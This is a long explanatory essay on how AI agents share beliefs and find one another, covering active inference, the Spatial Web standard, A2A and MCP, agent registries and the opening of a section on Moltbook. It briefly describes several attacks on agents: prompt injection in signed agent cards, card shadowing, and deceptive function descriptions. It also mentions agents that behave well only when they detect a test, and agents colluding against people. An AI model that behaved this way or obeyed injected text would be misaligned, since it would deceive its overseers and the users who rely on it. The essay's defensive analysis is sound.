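Suppose the hall sensor also reports to an agent that controls the lights. Each agent reaches odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that someone is at home. The lighting agent then sends its estimate to the heating agent. If the heating agent treats this as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds and gets 16 to 1, which raises its estimate from 80% to 94% even though the sensor fired only once. A third agent that passed on the same report would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or 98%.

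The false confidence does harm when an action depends on it. Suppose the agent heats the house only if it is at least 90% sure that someone is in. The true probability is 80%, so it would heat an empty house one time in five while expecting to do so about one time in 17. The mistake would not show up in its free energy, because 94% is the belief with the lowest free energy in a model that contains two independent reports.

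In belief propagation, the standard method for passing such messages, an agent leaves out of each message whatever it received from the neighbour it is writing to. This partial safeguard stops two agents from passing the same information back and forth, and it makes the answers exact in a network without loops, where evidence can reach each agent by only one path. The sensor and the two agents, however, form a loop. The lighting agent does not send the heating agent's information back to it, but it still passes on what it received from the sensor.

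Engineers have several ways to deal with loops, and each has a cost:

- They can merge the members of a loop into one large node, which gives exact answers. The computation grows very quickly with the size of the node, and someone has to know the layout of the whole network.
- They can run belief propagation anyway. The results are often good, but the method may become overconfident or never settle.
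- They can discount messages that might overlap. If the heating agent averaged the two reports (on a logarithmic scale) instead of multiplying them, it would stay at 4 to 1. It would also stay there if the reports really were independent, and so waste good evidence.
- They can label each message with the original readings behind it, so that receivers discard duplicates. The labels may reveal private information, and a dishonest sender can falsify them.

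Friston and colleagues propose a related method, variational message passing. It counts each observation once if the whole network uses a single joint model in which that observation appears once. Such a model is hard to guarantee when thousands of strangers maintain its parts. The method also ignores some of the dependence between variables, which can cause overconfidence.

Their requirement that messages include their origin would help, but probably not enough. They compare it to groups of neurons receiving spatially addressed signals, which suggests that the origin is the sender's address. If so, the heating agent would know that the message came from the lighting agent but not that the lighting agent had relied on the hall sensor. They also acknowledge in a footnote that agents with preferences about whom they listen to can form echo chambers.

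### The road map, the ethics and the critics

The white paper labels current AI S0 and sets out four stages beyond it. It rates each stage on progress in theory, working demonstration and large-scale deployment.

| Stage | What an agent can do | Theory | Demonstration | Deployment | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, sentient | Update beliefs and act to reduce uncertainty | Established | Established | Provisional | 6 months |
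| S2, sophisticated | Plan by what it would come to believe | Established | Established | Provisional | 1 year |
| S3, sympathetic | Take the perspective of users and other agents | Established | Provisional | Provisional | 2 years |
| S4, shared | Join a collective intelligence | Established | Aspirational | Aspirational | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means responsive to sensory input, and Friston and colleagues stress that it does not imply consciousness. They equate S2 with what others call artificial general intelligence, and S4 with superintelligence. The first three time frames had ended by January 2026, even if they are counted from the 2024 revision. Today's language-model agents are a form of deep learning, which the paper puts at S0.

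The white paper rates S4, the stage that matters most for a web of interacting systems, as not yet demonstrated. It rates the theory for S4 as "established", but that rating rests on four works, three of which share authors with the white paper. All 20 authors belong to VERSES's research laboratory and the company funded the work, so they had a commercial interest in presenting active inference as the way forward. This does not make the mathematics wrong, but independent tests would be stronger evidence than the authors' own ratings.

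Independent critics have concentrated on the theory of active inference. A common objection is that it applies to too much. Friston and colleagues hold that everything that persists can be described as performing inference, and in a footnote they include rocks, though not as agents. A principle this general gives engineers little guidance, and Friston and colleagues accept that it does not specify how a particular system should carry out the inference. The theory also separates an agent from its surroundings by a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that this boundary is a feature of a scientist's model, and that treating it as a real edge in the world requires philosophical assumptions that the mathematics does not supply. If both objections are right, a network that exchanges probabilities could still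 work well, but its designers could no longer cite first principles as evidence that it would.

In the ethics section of their white paper, Friston and colleagues argue that the network must protect individuality, for practical as well as moral reasons. Members with different experience contribute information that the others lack, so a colony of near-identical ants is a poor model for the network. The outcomes they want to avoid therefore include the loss of a healthy diversity of perspectives and relationships like those of predator and prey. They expect explicit models to make agents easier to audit than current "black box" systems, since an investigator could query an agent's beliefs directly. They also concede that biased data would still produce biased systems, that people could abuse power over the network, and that technical measures alone cannot solve these problems. The section does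 not discuss agents that deliberately send false beliefs. Diversity might limit the damage if agents compared independent sources, but double counting can make one source look like many.

### Rules for places and machines

Friston and colleagues concluded that the first step should be a common language and protocol with built-in spatial addresses. They pointed to a working group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which approved the resulting standard, IEEE 2874-2025, on 28 May 2025 (IEEE, 2025). Its content is identical to a document that the Spatial Web Foundation had supplied. Gabriel René, who chairs the working group, founded the foundation with Dan Mapes, and both co-wrote the white paper with Friston. A small group of people therefore helped to write the theory, supply the standard's text and run the committee.

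The standard has two main parts. The Hyperspace Modeling Language (HSML) describes things, places, actions and rules, much as an ontology does. The Hyperspace Transaction Protocol (HSTP) carries requests between computers. "Hyperspace" here means any set of elements with paths between them, so the term covers an organisation's structure as well as a street map. Slides on a draft of the standard, the IEEE P2874 Working Group's *Spatial Web Protocol, Architecture and Governance*, define the main terms. The right-hand column applies them to an invented case in which a drone delivers medicine to Elm Clinic.

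| Term | Meaning | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Anything with a lasting identity, such as a place, thing, person or organisation | The clinic, its courtyard, the city and the drone |
| Agent | A domain that senses its environment, keeps a model of it and acts towards goals | The drone with its software |
| Activity | An action, with its preconditions and consequences | Landing with a parcel |
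| Credential | Information that lets its holder make verifiable claims | The operator's licence |
| Norm | A rule that binds the members of a group or domain | No landings while patients are in the courtyard |
| Contract | An activity tied to particular agents, places and times | This drone lands here between 14:00 and 14:10 |

The drone would find the courtyard with a spatial query and send an HSTP message describing the proposed landing. Software acting for the courtyard's authority would check the operator's credential and compare the landing with the norms. It could approve the landing, prohibit it, ask for changes or write a narrower activity, such as landing only at the north end.

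Norms from the clinic, the city and the country might all apply, and they might conflict. For example, the clinic might permit night landings for emergencies while the city forbids them. The IEEE P2874 Working Group requires the architecture to represent such conflicts, but someone still has to decide which rule takes precedence.

According to the abstract of a talk, *The Spatial Web as a Knowledge Graph*, rules like these sit inside each application's code in most current systems. Publishing them in a common format would let other companies' machines follow them and let auditors read them. A check before the landing could also prevent harm that an inspector would otherwise discover afterwards.

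However, the check covers only what the drone's software declares. A drone that lands without requesting permission needs some physical or legal restraint, and an operator with a valid licence can still fly badly. Somebody also has to turn "while patients are in the courtyard" into a test a machine can perform. If that test depends on one camera, a fault in the camera changes what the rule permits.

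### How much of the Spatial Web exists

IEEE's approval did not produce a complete set of instructions for building the Spatial Web. IEEE describes the standard as a reference model that sets requirements for implementation specifications still to come. According to *IEEE Spatial Web Standard Approved*, an announcement from 2025, implementation standards were under development for five components:

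- HSML
- HSTP
- the Universal Domain Graph, a distributed record of how all known domains relate to each other
- a framework for developing agents
- architectures for particular fields

A recommended practice would follow for the sixth component, governance. Until these exist, two companies could both follow IEEE 2874 and still build systems that cannot communicate with each other.

The promoters described the approval in stronger terms. The Spatial Web Foundation (2025) announced that IEEE had ratified HSML and HSTP, and its director of operations compared the ratification to the launch of TCP/IP, the basic protocols of the internet. VERSES's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* compared the Spatial Web to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Those technologies have detailed specifications that manufacturers can build from, which the Spatial Web did not yet have.

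The Spatial Web Foundation's *Spatial Web Identifiers (SWIDs) and SWID Documents Implementation Specification* (2025), a draft at version 0.1.0, bases each identifier on a W3C standard for decentralised identifiers, which owners can create without asking a central authority. Each identifier leads to a document that lists at least one address for HSTP messages and can also hold public keys. Owners may then register the identifier and receive a credential that shows membership of a domain. The draft's design goals state that a registry ensures each identifier is unique, but also that most identifiers will not appear in a centralised registry. A registry cannot check identifiers it has never received, so their uniqueness would have to come from the way owners generate them.

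The example credential in the draft belongs to a member of a loyalty programme and is valid for nine years. That may be harmless for a loyalty card, but a drone's software could change many times in that period, and its credential would stay valid unless somebody withdrew it.

The best-known user is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which worked with VERSES on a simulation of the lunar surface, aiming to connect digital twins (detailed software models of physical objects) from different organisations in real time. Asian Surveying & Mapping reported that JPL's Ed Chow had presented initial results at a workshop there. An October 2025 presentation, *Spatial Web to the Open Geospatial Consortium*, also cited JPL's work, alongside example applications in warehouses, supply chains and smart cities. A simulation is a sensible place to start because mistakes in it do no damage, but that also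 means it provides little evidence about how strangers' machines would behave in a real street.

An EU drone project, Flying Forward 2020, tested the related idea of machine-readable law. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it converted individual sentences of flight regulations into machine-readable instructions and built a database that operators and municipalities could query. CORDIS's *A living lab for urban air mobility* lists test sites in Eindhoven, Milan, Oulu, Tartu and Zaragoza, and quotes a partner who hoped the work would support "spatial web applications". The project is evidence that people can encode some real rules for machines, but it is much weaker evidence for HSML, since encoding the rules does not depend on that language.

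### Devices that describe what they can do

In hypermedia multi-agent systems, software agents learn what they can do from the pages and devices they visit, much as people can use an online shop without a manual because each page shows the relevant links and buttons. An agent reads which actions, or affordances, a page or device offers, takes one and receives a new set of choices. Ilin's 2025 workshop paper, *Converging Hypermedia, Protocols, and Knowledge Architectures*, traces the approach to *A Decade in Hindsight*, which Ciortea and colleagues published in 2019.

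The Web of Things, a set of W3C standards, extends the principle to devices. Each device comes with a description that lists its properties (which an agent can read), its actions (which change something) and its events (which the device announces). A shortened description of an invented thermostat might look like this:

```
{
  "title": "Hall thermostat",
  "properties": {
    "temperature": { "type": "number", "readOnly": true,
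                     "forms": [{ "href": "/temperature" }] }
  },
  "actions": {
    "setTarget": { "input": { "type": "number", "minimum": 5, "maximum": 25 },
                   "forms": [{ "href": "/target" }] }
  },
  "events": {
    "windowOpened": { "forms": [{ "href": "/window" }] }
  }
}
```

An agent that has never dealt with this make of thermostat can learn from the description where to send a request and that it may set a target between 5 and 25 degrees. If the owner replaces the thermostat with one that also controls hot water, the agent finds the new action the next time it reads the description, so no programmer has to update the agent. The thermostat can enforce its limits by rejecting any number outside the range. If the limits exist only in the description, they depend on the agent following them.

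*Agents on the Web* (Boissier, Ciortea and colleagues, 2023) reports on a five-day seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where 39 researchers met to connect this work with the Semantic Web and multi-agent systems. The seminar pursued research opportunities that an earlier one at Dagstuhl had identified. Boissier, Ciortea and colleagues believed that the recent standards had made errands like Lucy's more practical. Participants showed 16 demonstrators, including one for a decentralised transport system, and set up a W3C community group to continue the work.

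One participant, Cleber Jorge Amaral, raised the problem of ensuring that such agents behave as expected. The web changes constantly, an agent may have several plans for the same goal, and some other agents may be malicious. Testers therefore find it hard to reproduce what happened, or to show that a new version of a system is at least as reliable as the old one. He asked how researchers could build realistic web environments for repeatable tests.

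Letting agents discover new devices makes this problem worse. Someone could test the heating agent thoroughly with one thermostat and one price feed, but next month it might find a car charger, a window motor and a neighbour's battery. Even if every device enforced its own limits, the combination could still do harm, for example if the agent opened the windows to cool one room and heated the rest of the house to compensate. Fixed connections between known devices are less useful but much easier to check.

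Ilin proposes combining Web of Things descriptions with the tools that language-model agents already use through the Model Context Protocol. He regards both as web resources that describe what an agent can do. He claims that live device data and structured knowledge would "drastically" improve the reliability of language-model agents. This is plausible for some errors, since an agent that can read a thermometer doesn't have to guess the temperature. But his example, a set of agents that find and summarise research papers, is a conceptual design without measurements. A language model could also misread an accurate description.

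### A web of causal models

The Gaia Network would extend belief sharing to whole models of the world. Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov proposed it as a contribution to AI safety. They envisage a web in which each address holds a causal, probabilistic model of one thing, such as a farm, a disease or a market. A causal model can answer "what if" questions, such as how much carbon a farm's soil would hold if the farmer planted soybeans instead of maize. The farm's model would combine its own data with information from models of similar farms and of the regional climate. Several models of the same thing could compete, and users would choose the one that predicted best. Agents would use reductions in free energy as a common unit for valuing knowledge.

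Kaufmann and Leventov present the network as a more practical version of the Open Agency Architecture. In that plan, very capable AI systems would help build one detailed simulation of the world, and people would use it to verify that an AI's policies avoid catastrophe before anyone used them. The Gaia Network would replace the single simulation with many small models, each connected to the part of the world it describes. Every model would be tested continually against reality, and a mistaken or deceptive one would soon make bad predictions. Kaufmann and Leventov also expect that a rogue AI would find it harder to gather resources secretly if much of the economy ran through a transparent network.

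Kaufmann and Leventov argue that the network would become more truthful through two effects that reinforce each other. If users can filter out bad models, the remaining knowledge improves as new observations correct it. If the network already contains good knowledge, bad models become easier to detect. But the same feedback could entrench errors. A network that began with many bad models, or that double-counted one popular error, could use its false knowledge to reject accurate new models. The network keeps old content, so users could go back and reassess it, but they would first need a reason to suspect the consensus. Kaufmann and Leventov also note that an agent that has assigned a probability of exactly zero or one can never correct it.

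Their 2023 prototype, Fangorn, modelled plots of land for conservation and farming projects in Colombia. Each plot's software combined project reports with satellite data to estimate the state of the land, then shared its results with other plots. The developers used GPT-4 to help turn expert knowledge and published research into the models. They report that pilot users wanted a finished product. But they had not fully built two important parts, the economic system and the trust models that would estimate whether a source was reliable. The safety argument depends on trust models, which an open network would need even though a small group of cooperating farms can manage without them.

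In the discussion of the proposal, one reader found it confusing and asked for a concrete example of a person's problem that the network would solve. He also asked what the network would add, since people could already build the example tools without it. The reply gave the example of a nutrition app that could sell anonymised data without negotiating with each buyer, and noted that environmental benefits are hard to prove to donors and buyers of carbon credits. It also acknowledged that a network with few models would offer its members little advantage. Semantic Web publishers had faced the same obstacle when there were no applications to use their data. The concession suggested that companies should build separate products first and connect them once sharing had become valuable.

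Kaufmann and Leventov acknowledge other risks. They do not know whether passing messages between models is enough to stop the network from getting stuck in a mistaken belief. AI agents in the network might also collude against people, and methods for preventing this still need research. A market that rewarded better models would also reward more general and capable agents, which could create pressure to build the kind of AI that the network was meant to make less dangerous.

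## How language-model agents find and use each other

Companies that build language-model agents first needed custom code for every connection between an agent and a calendar, a database or another company's agent. Their protocols replace that code with standard messages. This was a smaller problem than the one the Spatial Web and the Gaia Network took on, since both began as plans for a whole network. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents with tools and data. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let one agent hand work to another. An open-source community is developing the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) for agents that meet on the open internet without a shared platform.

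A modern version of Lucy's errand shows how much of a task these protocols cover. Suppose she asks her agent to book her mother a physiotherapy session at Elm Clinic on Thursday afternoon and a car to take her there. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a two-part guide for developers, sets out the messages that the agents would exchange under the current version of A2A.

### Finding the clinic's agent

Lucy's agent first requests a file from a fixed place on the clinic's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. This file, the agent card, describes the clinic's agent and gives the address for sending it work. A card with only the fields that A2A requires, as specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists them, might look like this (with a shortened web address):

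```
{
  "name": "Elm Clinic booking agent",
  "description": "Books physiotherapy sessions at Elm Clinic.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "elmclinic.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "pushNotifications": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
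    { "id": "book-session",
      "name": "Book a physiotherapy session",
      "description": "Finds a free time and reserves it.",
      "tags": ["physiotherapy", "wheelchair-accessible transport"] }
  ]
}
```

The interfaces appear in order of preference, and Lucy's agent uses the first one it supports. The skill's description is only a name, some tags and a sentence of ordinary text, so the agent's language model has to judge whether the skill fits the errand.

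The fixed location helps only an agent that already knows the clinic's domain name. Lucy might supply it, or the agent might find it through a web search or in a directory. Even with the domain name, an agent may be unable to read the card. Corti, which makes AI for healthcare, puts its cards in the standard location but requires a login token to read them, according to Corti's *Agent cards*. This works for existing customers, but Ghumare warns that new clients can't discover an agent whose card requires a token.

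### Checking where the card came from

If Lucy's agent downloads the card directly, the encrypted connection shows that the file came from whoever controls the clinic's domain. A card that arrives through a catalogue lacks this assurance, so A2A lets publishers sign their cards. To check a signature, software puts the card's fields in a standard order and spacing and fetches the publisher's public key. It then tests whether the signature matches the text, and the test fails if even one character has changed.

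This can stop an attack that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address where work is sent. But the attacker could sign the altered copy with a different key, so Lucy's agent has to know which key belongs to the clinic, and A2A does not provide that information.

A signature protects an agent card's integrity, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key, as Ghumare explains. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, therefore claims too much when its announcement *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes signed cards as a form of cryptographic identity verification. A signed card can also contain a prompt injection in its descriptions, which the client's language model reads.

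### Making the booking

Lucy's agent sends the clinic's agent a message asking for a 45-minute session on Thursday afternoon. The clinic's agent can answer at once or create a task with an identifier and a state, which may be submitted, working, waiting for input, waiting for authorisation, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Here the task moves to "waiting for input" because the clinic needs a referral number. Lucy's agent gets the number from her and sends it with the task's identifier.

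The clinic's agent now needs the appointment calendar, which is a tool rather than another agent, so it uses MCP. In simplified form, the request contains:

```
protocol version:  2026-07-28
client:            Elm Clinic booking agent, 2.1.0
tool:              find_free_times
arguments:         { "service": "physiotherapy", "day": "2026-12-10" }
```

Before July 2026, an MCP client and server opened each session with a handshake, and both had to keep track of the session. Each request now contains everything the server needs, so any of an operator's machines can answer it. This removes the mismatch with ordinary web servers that had hampered FIPA's agents two decades earlier. If a tool needs confirmation, the server replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase said in the project's release announcement (Model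 Context Protocol, 2026) that this would let its tools ask users before running a query that deletes data.

Lucy's agent sees none of this exchange. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a client has no access to its model, memory, tools or plan. This protects the clinic's internal systems and lets the clinic replace its calendar without telling anyone. But "completed" is therefore only the clinic agent's own report, and A2A cannot check that the calendar contains the appointment.

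### Handing the car to another agent

Elm Clinic offers transport through a taxi firm, so its agent repeats the same steps with the firm's agent, reading its card, checking the signature and sending a request. The taxi agent finds a car for $18 and sets its task to "waiting for authorisation" because the charge needs approval. The clinic's agent gives its own task the same status, which passes the approval request to Lucy's agent, and Lucy approves.

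Ghumare explains two rules that apply here. First, Lucy's payment credentials should travel over a separate channel that the requesting agent controls, because every agent in the chain could read anything sent through the chain. Second, the "waiting for authorisation" state does not itself grant permission. If Lucy supplies a credential for this charge, the taxi agent must not assume that it covers later messages about the same task.

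A2A leaves payment to other protocols. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which users sign "mandates" that record what an agent may buy. The taxi firm could use a mandate to check that Lucy had approved the fare, and she could later use it to dispute a larger charge.

When the work is done, the clinic's agent returns the result as an artifact, here a document with the appointment time and the car's details. To follow progress, Lucy's agent can poll the task, keep a connection open or register an address for notifications. A2A requires at least one attempt to deliver each notification and allows duplicates, so the receiver has to recognise repeats; otherwise, an agent that pays each time it receives a "completed" message might pay twice.

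Suppose instead that the clinic completed its booking as a separate task and the taxi firm then cancelled the car. A2A treats an attempt to cancel a completed task as an error, so Lucy's agent would have to send a new request to cancel the appointment, and the clinic might refuse or charge a fee. Databases often group changes so that they all succeed or all fail, but A2A does not offer this across tasks that belong to different companies.

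### What each protocol standardises, and who controls it

| Protocol | What it standardises | Version | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | How an agent uses tools and data | Release of 28 July 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation |
| A2A | How an agent delegates work to another | 1.0, final since March 2026 | The same foundation, since August 2026 |
| ANP | How agents without a shared platform identify each other and agree on a format | Drafts | An open-source project, with drafts in a W3C community group |

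ANP relies less on prior arrangements than A2A does. Like the Spatial Web, it gives each agent a decentralised identifier that others can use to find its public keys. Lucy's agent could sign its first request to the clinic, and the clinic could check the signature, without either having an account with the other. If the two agents share no message format, ANP lets them negotiate one in ordinary language and generate code to handle it. This helps agents with no prior contact, but it makes testing harder because nobody has seen the format before the agents start using it.

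ANP is also less settled. The W3C AI Agent Protocol Community Group hosts its white paper, and W3C (2025) announced the group's first draft protocol specification that August. One of ANP's software libraries had reached version 0.8.7, according to Docs.rs' *anp*. The W3C's name on the drafts is not an endorsement, since volunteers propose and run such groups, and the W3C notes that the groups do not necessarily represent its members or staff.

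Even a settled protocol is hard to change when nobody can update all its users. Version 1.0 of A2A renamed its methods and task states and changed its message format, which broke every program written to read version 0.3. Servers treat an agent that leaves out the version number as a 0.3 client, and a server that supports only 1.0 will reject its requests. Operators can support both versions, but they then have to maintain the old one until the last client has upgraded. The official JavaScript library took four months to support the new specification.

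Engineers are also trying to create a standard through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols. According to draft minutes from the IETF (2026), they met in Vienna on 23 July to consider forming a working group on agent communication. The draft charter covered messages that agents exchange with each other, with tools and with people. Forkast reports that the meeting rejected this scope by 124 to 38, although participants broadly agreed that agents needed a common language.

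### Websites that serve agents directly

If Elm Clinic doesn't want to run its own agent, it could use NLWeb or WebMCP, two other projects that let a website serve visiting agents directly.

In May 2025, Microsoft released NLWeb, an open-source project led by R.V. Guha, who helped create RDF and schema.org. A clinic, for example, could load its schema.org data into NLWeb, and a person or an agent could then ask which of its physiotherapists treat back pain. The software searches for matching entries, uses a language model to rank them and returns them as structured data. Each NLWeb service is also an MCP server, so agents can call it as a tool. This gives publishers a new use for their schema.org data, but the answers depend on how complete and current that data is.

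WebMCP lets a web page offer actions to an agent in the browser. Engineers from Google and Microsoft are developing it in a W3C community group, and Google has released an early version for testing in Chrome. The clinic's booking page would give the browser a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. Lucy's agent could then call a booking function with a date and a referral number instead of working out which boxes to fill and which button to press. The function runs inside the page and uses Lucy's existing login, and she can watch what happens.

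The clinic can reuse the code behind its existing form and doesn't have to run a separate MCP server. However, the functions are available only while the page is open, so an agent must find and load the page before it can learn which functions it offers. The agent also has to rely on the page's own descriptions, so a dishonest shop could describe a function as a price check when it actually places an order.

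### Where agents could look each other up

An agent that does not know the clinic's domain needs a directory to find it. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compared five directory designs but did not measure their performance. Several of the researchers are deploying two of the designs, NANDA and AGNTCY, which they discuss favourably. The table covers those two and four others.

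| Design | Who keeps the list | How Lucy's agent would find the clinic | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central listing (MCP Registry) | One service | Search the list or a copy of it | Publishers depend on one operator's rules |
| Self-published cards (A2A) | Nobody | Visit the clinic's domain | The agent must already know the domain |
| Distributed hash table (AGNTCY) | Many servers, each with a part | Look up a skill | Publishers must classify skills in the same way |
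| NANDA index | Several linked indexes | Look up a name, then fetch the details | Short-lived credentials need constant renewal |
| Agent Name Service | A registry with a certificate authority | Look up a structured name | Somebody must allocate the names |
| Root, registries and resolvers | Many registries under one root | Ask a resolver for a capability | The root decides which registries count |

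The MCP Registry lists tools rather than agents. Publishers log in through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and must prove that they control a domain before using it in a tool's name. The registry holds only descriptions of the tools, and the sites that distribute the code are responsible for its security. Applications keep local copies of the list, so if the registry went offline, they could still search those copies but would not receive new entries.

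A distributed hash table avoids a single operator by spreading the directory over many servers. A function turns each entry's key into a number, and the servers whose own numbers are closest to it store the entry. A searcher queries any server it knows, which points it to servers closer to the target. In Kademlia, which AGNTCY uses, each step at least halves the remaining distance, so a search among a million servers takes about 20 steps at most.

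In AGNTCY, looking up a skill returns fingerprints of the matching agents' records, and a second lookup finds servers that hold copies. The searcher computes the fingerprint of the copy it receives and discards the copy if that fingerprint doesn't match the one from the first lookup, so it does not have to trust the server. The search still fails if a clinic filed its record under "rehabilitation" and a patient's agent looks up "physiotherapy". AGNTCY therefore needs a shared classification of skills, and agreeing on a shared vocabulary was also a problem for the Semantic Web.

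The NANDA index, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, separates an agent's name from the details that change. It stores a signed record of at most 120 bytes that points to a longer document, which the agent's operator can host and update. The signature takes up 64 of those bytes, so the name and web addresses must fit in the rest. A second address can lead to a private copy of the document, which makes it harder to see who is looking up whom.

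The credentials in NANDA's documents often last less than five minutes, whereas the Spatial Web's example credential lasted nine years. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key, but they also require the issuer's computers to keep working, because a ten-minute outage could leave honest agents without valid credentials.

Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, would put much of the description into the name itself. The clinic's agent might be called `a2a://bookingAgent.Physiotherapy.ElmClinic.v2.1.0`, which gives the protocol, the agent, its capability, its provider and its version. A lookup proceeds as follows:

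1. The service splits the name into its parts and finds matching agents in the registry.
2. If there are several versions, it picks the newest one that the requester can use.
3. It checks the signature on the record and the chain of certificates behind it.
4. It returns the agent's address, which the requester may reuse for a set time (by default, five minutes).

Somebody has to stop a stranger from registering "ElmClinic" before the clinic does, and Huang and colleagues suggest a body similar to ICANN, which oversees domain names. But disputes over capability names could be harder to settle than those over company names, because a hospital, a massage parlour and a software company might all have a reasonable claim to "Physiotherapy".

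### A registry under test

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer directory of agents, built and measured by a team mostly from the China Internet Network Information Center. A root keeps the list of approved registries, the registries check and publish agents' details, and resolvers copy those details and answer searches. An agent keeps its existing name and adds its registry's suffix, so abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. Registries also record changes in a public log, which makes secret alterations detectable.

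| Operation | Average time | 95% finished within | 99% finished within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent | 58 ms | 127 ms | 153 ms | More than 19,000 |
| Finding an agent | 25 ms | 32 ms | 165 ms | More than 29,000 |

At that rate, the prototype could register a billion agents in about 15 hours, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to such a directory. However, Zhang and colleagues ran each component on its own server and do not report how many agents the directory held during the test, and searching a billion entries is much harder than searching a thousand. Registration also included checking that the applicant controlled its domain, which can take much longer than 58 milliseconds on the public internet because changes to a domain's records take time to spread.

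The design also gives the root a lot of power. If it withdraws a registry's approval, resolvers drop every agent in that registry, including the honest ones. This allows a quick response to a compromised registry, but a mistaken or politically motivated withdrawal would cut off just as many agents.

### The "Agentic Web" as forecast and as built

In *Agentic Web*, Yang and colleagues (2025) predict that such protocols will be part of a new era of the internet, after the PC web and the mobile web, in which people state a goal and agents carry it out, mostly by dealing with other agents. Their framework has three dimensions: intelligence (understanding and planning), interaction (links to tools and other agents) and economics (how agents create and exchange value). They also expect an "agent attention economy", in which services compete to be selected by agents as websites now compete for human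 clicks.

Tool use is the best-established part of the interaction dimension. The Model Context Protocol project reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase in monthly downloads that year. Downloads exaggerate adoption because automated systems often fetch the same library each time they build a program. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, provides a closer measure of actual use. It says agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month.

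There is less evidence of agents working with agents they have no prior connection to. The Agentic AI Foundation lists A2A deployments in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, and the messaging app WeChat is connecting with such assistants so that people can start calls and send messages through them. Agents in these systems do delegate tasks to each other, but the phone maker and the app's developer arrange the connection in advance, whereas Lucy's agent discovers a clinic on its own. The foundation also reports support from more than 150 organisations, but that number does not measure how many tasks their agents exchange.

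The economic effects of agents choosing one another are still mostly forecasts. AP2 offers a way to authorise payments, and Ghumare already compares the examples on an agent card to product copy, because other agents read them when choosing where to send work. If agents come to make many such choices, companies will have a strong incentive to write cards to win business rather than to inform. Doctorow described the same problem with metadata in 2001.

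Le Hegaret doubts that MCP will ever offer as many endpoints as there are websites, because service providers can keep relying on what browsers already do. The W3C sets browser standards, so it has an institutional interest in this outcome. The AI Agent Protocol Community Group takes almost the opposite view in its white paper, arguing that interfaces designed for people slow agents down, and that closed data stores and a lack of standard protocols hold them back further.

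Forter's Black Friday figures support Le Hegaret's view, since most orders bypassed such protocols. The disagreement may narrow if WebMCP succeeds, because agents would then stay in the browser but call functions instead of reading buttons. A small clinic could add these functions to its website without running an agent or joining a registry. Many agents would then affect one another mainly through shared pages and services rather than direct messages.

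### What a valid card cannot settle

In Lucy's errand, the card could falsely list the clinic as accepting the Silver Plan even if every technical check succeeds: the card has a valid signature, the registry has confirmed the clinic's domain, and both agents use the right version of A2A. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not guarantee that a registered agent provides a good service or behaves benignly. A registry could ask the insurer to confirm that the clinic accepts the plan, but this would require a separate arrangement with the insurer, and similar ones for every other kind of claim.

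Competence is harder to check because it varies from task to task. Huang and colleagues propose sending an agent a challenge with a known answer. For example, the registry would test an agent that claims to detect the mood of a text by sending it a text whose mood is already known. This suits tasks with quick, harmless answers. A test of the clinic's agent would either make a real appointment, which someone then has to cancel, or use a practice calendar that may not behave like the real one. A dishonest agent might also recognise the test and take more care with it than with ordinary requests. Even an honest operator could replace the agent's language model the next day without changing the card, and the old test result would then describe a system no longer in use.

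Agents can also use the same words for different things. A2A gives skills names, tags and examples but no formal definitions. The clinic's card uses the tag "wheelchair-accessible transport" to mean a vehicle with a ramp, while the taxi firm uses it for any car with room for a folded wheelchair. Lucy's mother cannot leave her wheelchair, so she needs the ramp. Both agents report their tasks as completed, and nobody notices the mistake until an ordinary car arrives at her house on Thursday afternoon.

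## Moltbook, an open network of agents in operation

Strangers' agents rarely meet the way Lucy's agent met the clinic's, because companies usually arrange the connections in advance. The best-measured exception is Moltbook, a Reddit-like online forum with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, while people just read. It opened in late January 2026, and within a week people were sharing screenshots in which agents appeared to have founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and called for an end to humanity. Several research groups used the forum's public data to check how much of this the agents had done by themselves.

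Most participants ran OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal agent. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, began it as a weekend project in November 2025 (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, 2026). He first called it ClawdBot, then renamed it Moltbot and then OpenClaw in the last days of January.

### Instructions from one server

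OpenClaw runs continuously on its owner's computer. A background program called the gateway connects the language model to the owner's messaging apps and lets it use tools, such as a web browser or the computer's command line. Skills are text files that explain how to do particular tasks, and by February a public registry offered more than 5,700 of them. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist, so it can act without being asked.

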